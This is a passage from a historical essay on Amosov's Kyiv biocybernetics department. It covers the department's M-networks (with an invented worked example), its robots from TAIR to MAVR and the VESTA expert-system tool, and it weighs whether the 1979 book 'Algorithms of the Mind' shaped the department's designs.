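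Amosov expressed these views at 88, so they don't show whether he saw a danger in such machines in 1979 or in "Human Nature" (1983). *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department* describes that book as one of the later works in which he developed the theory further.

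## The department's networks and robots

By 1973 Amosov's department could implement his theory using a type of network called an M-network. Each node in an M-network stands for a whole model, such as "bench" or "turn aside", and the links between nodes pass on excitation or inhibition. That year Amosov and five colleagues described planning and decision making as semantic networks and reported some experiments. Amosov and three of them also co-wrote "Automata and Intelligent Behavior" (1973). The other two, Ernst Kussul and V. D. Fomenko, published a paper with Amosov in 1975 on the department's first robot.

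A semantic network is a map of concepts. Its links usually record facts, such as that a bench is an obstacle, and a separate program searches them to answer questions. In an M-network, the nodes have levels of activity, and an active node raises or lowers the activity of the nodes it connects to. The word "active" in the title of a conference paper by Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina (1975), *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control*, presumably refers to this activity.

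### How one model takes control

At each step, a node adds up the excitation it receives from outside and from other nodes, and subtracts the inhibition. The amplification and inhibition system, which Amosov first proposed as a hypothesis about the brain, then strengthens the most active node and weakens the rest. The strengthened node controls behaviour until another becomes more active.

A made-up network of three nodes can show this. Its nodes, numbers and exact arithmetic do not come from the 1973 publications. A robot is crossing a park, and its network has the nodes "target", "obstacle" and "turn aside".

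- "Target" gets a constant signal of 5 from outside, because the robot always has somewhere to go.
- "Obstacle" gets a signal of 6 when the rangefinder detects something close, and otherwise 0.
- A link of strength +1 runs from "obstacle" to "turn aside", and a link of strength −0.25 runs from "obstacle" to "target".

A link passes on the sender's activity from the previous step, multiplied by the link's strength. Activity can't fall below zero. Once every node has its total, the amplification and inhibition system doubles the highest total and halves the other two. In the table, each group of three numbers gives the activity of "target", "obstacle" and "turn aside", in that order.

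| Step | Situation | Totals | After amplification and inhibition | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The path is clear | 5, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | Target |
| 2 | A bench comes into range | 5, 6, 0 | 2.5, 12, 0 | Obstacle |
| 3 | The bench is still there | 2, 6, 12 | 1, 3, 24 | Turn aside |
| 4 | The robot has turned and the bench is out of range | 4.25, 0, 3 | 8.5, 0, 1.5 | Target |

In step 3, for instance, "target" receives 5 from outside and loses a quarter of 12, which leaves 2. "Turn aside" receives the whole 12 and wins. The robot turns, the bench drops out of range, and "target" wins again. The turn comes from the strengths of the links and the competition between the nodes, as the program has no line that reads "if there is a bench, turn".

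Without the amplification and inhibition system, "obstacle" would have an activity of only 6 at step 2. It would pass 6 to "turn aside", and the two nodes would tie at step 3. The system prevents this tie, but a central mechanism is convenient, not necessary, in a network this small. An engineer could get a similar result without it by doubling the strength of the link from "obstacle" to "turn aside", although the turn would last one step longer.

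### Nodes with names

An engineer can see what the network in the step 3 example is doing because its most active node is called "turn aside". Networks that learn their own features are much harder to read. Their designers choose the number of nodes and the training method. Training then adjusts the links until the outputs are right, but nobody decides what an inner node stands for. It may respond to something with a name, such as an edge, or to a mixture that has no name.

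To make an M-network readable, somebody has to choose its nodes and at least the initial links. Three nodes allow six one-way links, 100 nodes allow 9,900, and 1,000 allow 999,000. Most of these links would have zero strength in practice, but a person still has to work out which ones. The designer also has to foresee what the network will encounter. A robot with nodes for people, trees and benches has no node for a rope stretched between two trees. Training can change the strength of existing links, as Amosov's theory requires, but that alone won't add a missing node.

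### TAIR in the park

Kussul started and supervised the department's robot work, and later succeeded Amosov as head of the department. According to *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, Amosov "strongly objected" to this digression into hardware until his colleagues reassured him. The history does not give his reasons. He may have thought that a wheeled robot had little to do with his subject, the mind of a person living in society, because a robot driving through a park does not need social feelings such as a sense of duty.

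The same history, however, traces the robots largely to Amosov's ambition to model mental functions together. A model of a whole mind needs a world to perceive and act in, which either a simulation or a real park can provide. Amosov could therefore have wanted the simulation even though his theory made the park an obvious next step. The department was also under some pressure to produce practical results, and a robot that carried loads was a plausible one.

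Kussul's group built the department's first robot, TAIR, between 1972 and 1975. The name stands for Transport Automatic Integral Robot, and according to the department's history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. TAIR was a three-wheeled motorized cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its network was built in hardware, with transistor circuits as nodes and resistors as the links between them.

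The department was then on the premises of Amosov's heart clinic, and the engineers tested TAIR in the park nearby. They gave it the coordinates of a point, and it had to get there without running into people, trees or benches. In 1975 they presented the results at the Fourth International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi, with a short film of the robot. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975), their conference paper, described the network's inputs and general structure and set out a programme for investigating and refining such networks further. The three names are in Russian alphabetical order, so Amosov's share of the work can't be inferred from his being listed first.

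TAIR moved purposefully outdoors and avoided obstacles. The department concluded that a fully autonomous robot run by a hardware network was possible in principle. One working machine is enough to establish that, but not that the network was a good way to control the robot. The department's history reports no distances, collision counts or failures, and does not compare the network with an ordinary control program given the same cart and sensors.

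TAIR also used only a small part of Amosov's algorithm of intelligence. It had to perceive, judge what was in its way, choose a direction and move. People set its goal, so it was what Amosov later called a "robot mind". Its success supports the idea that competing models can steer a body, but it didn't test the more ambitious parts of the theory, such as consciousness and convictions.

Less encouragingly, the park trials also showed the department that organising a robot's interaction with a natural environment was complex and that the networks would have to be trainable. An ordinary resistor has a fixed value, so if the robot turns too late to avoid a person walking towards it, somebody has to change the component. Engineers cannot foresee every such case in a park. Amosov's theory had included learning from the start, and after the trials the department also saw it as an engineering requirement.

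### From MALYSH to MAVR

In 1979 the department built its next robot, MALYSH ("little one"), to address that requirement directly. It was a prototype for studying what teachable robots with network control could do. The department's history does not report how well MALYSH learned, so the robot is evidence of what the engineers thought was missing, but not of whether they supplied it.

STAR followed in 1980–81. The engineers used it as a small stand-in to work out control algorithms for a "large" transport robot based on a commercial truck loader. Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982) addressed the problem TAIR had faced in the park, controlling a robot among obstacles, in *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, published in the journal "Avtomatika i Telemekhanika" ("Automation and Remote Control").

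Robotics was popular in the USSR in the 1980s, and the party and the government issued direct instructions about its importance, which gave many people in artificial intelligence somewhere to work. The Ministry of Defence ordered the department's last robot, MAVR (1984–86), as a step towards an autonomous vehicle for rough ground. MAVR had optical sensors, a rangefinder and touch sensors. An onboard network processed their signals, a decision-making block chose the direction of movement or some other action, and motors and other mechanisms carried it out.

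MAVR's most distinctive feature was its barrel-shaped wheels, which held the control circuits to protect them. The department's history praises the robot's manoeuvrability and the safety of its circuits. Those are real achievements, but they have little to do with a theory of mind. A robot can cross rough ground well because of its wheels, so without test results it is hard to tell how much the network contributed.

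The department's robot period ended with MAVR. Soviet industry could not effectively use the intelligent devices that scientists offered it, and the boom faded. The cause was a lack of demand, so the decline isn't evidence for or against the networks. The department's joint monograph, "Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots", summed up its main work of the 1980s and covered much more than robots.

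### VESTA, and what replaced the named node

The monograph also covered expert systems, programs that give advice based on specialists' knowledge. Much of that knowledge is vague. A surgeon may be sure that a weak heart makes an operation riskier without being able to say by how much. The department developed VESTA, a software tool that helped experts express such judgements as a neural network themselves. VESTA then automatically converted the network into a decision-support system.

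For example, the surgeon might create nodes for "weak heart", "advanced age" and "operate", then make the link from "weak heart" to "operate" strongly inhibitory and the link from "advanced age" to "operate" mildly inhibitory. The surgeon could then test the network on familiar cases and adjust the links if the advice looked wrong. This is close to the heuristic modelling that Amosov proposed in the 1960s.

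Named nodes suit this kind of work much better than they suit a robot in a park. The expert already has the concepts and needs to be able to check the network, and the list of relevant factors is fairly short. But VESTA could only be as good as the judgements people put into it, so an expert who was wrong about the effect of age would build that error into the network.

Kussul later worked with Dmitri Rachkovskij on a different kind of network, in which a concept is represented as a pattern spread over many nodes. Rachkovskij and Kussul (2000) argued in *Building large-scale hierarchical models of the world with binary sparse distributed representations* that researchers broadly agreed on the architecture of a "world model", the store of knowledge an agent needs for intelligent behaviour, but that most proposals for building one were computationally and neurobiologically implausible. They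 favoured distributed patterns because these can hold a huge amount of information and express similarity flexibly.

A network with six nodes can represent six concepts if each concept has its own node. If each concept is instead a pair of active nodes, the network can represent 15, and "bench" and "chair" can share a node to show that they are alike. The advantage is much greater with thousands of nodes. But a single node no longer has a meaning of its own, so an engineer can't read the network's state by looking at its most active node.

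These codes were used in an architecture called associative-projective neural networks. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021), the architecture was meant to show how to build a complex hierarchical model of the world, like the one presumably in the brains of people and higher animals, as a step towards artificial intelligence. Separate hierarchies handle senses such as vision and hearing, and more abstract matters such as language, planning and reasoning. Each module has a memory that can restore a whole stored pattern from part of it. The model also includes information about the agent itself and helps the agent predict the results of its actions.

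Much of this, including the levels of models, prediction and a model of oneself, would have been familiar to a reader of Amosov in the 1960s. The resemblance and Kussul's long career in the department make some influence likely, although other researchers had reached similar views of the world model. Kussul and Rachkovskij kept the hierarchy but gave up the M-network's most characteristic feature, the node that stands for a whole concept. The survey lists as an open problem how to work with an object that may belong to several levels and modules at once. Amosov's "families" of models, in which a bus is at the same time a sight, a word and a danger, would have the same problem.

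### Did the 1979 book influence the engineers?

"Algorithms of the Mind" appeared too late to influence much of this work. The M-network was published six years before the book, and TAIR's trials ended four years before it. MALYSH dates from the same year. Amosov's colleagues may well have known his ideas before publication, but TAIR's need for a trainable network is enough to explain why they built one.

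The later projects can also be explained without the book. STAR supported the plan for a robot truck loader, and the Ministry of Defence ordered MAVR. The book seems most likely to have influenced VESTA, which turned people's judgements into working models, but Amosov had already described that method in his 1968 booklet.

The department's history calls the 1965 monograph the "bible" of several generations of its researchers "for a couple of decades", a period that includes every machine from TAIR to MAVR. The history mentions "Algorithms of the Mind" once, in a list of four later works that developed the monograph's ideas, and does not link it to any machine or design choice.

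Former members of the department later gave Amosov general credit. Kasatkina, Kasatkin and colleagues (2013) published an article titled *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov in neural information technologies*. Kasatkina and Kasatkin were well placed to judge, since they had been his co-authors in 1973. But 2013 was also the centenary of his birth, a natural occasion for a tribute, and the title could refer to his ideas of 1965 as easily as to those of 1979.

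The department's history contains no direct evidence that the 1979 book influenced its designs, such as an engineer citing the book or somebody tracing a design decision to it. This absence is weak evidence against an influence, because the history is short and rarely explains where particular designs came from. The reference lists of the department's technical papers from the 1980s would be a better test, although even a citation could be a courtesy to the head of the department.

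It is at least as plausible that the department's work influenced Amosov. By 1979 he had seen his colleagues run networks of models for years and send one of them round a park. That experience may be why his 2002 restatement treated the amplification and inhibition system mainly as a part of the department's models.
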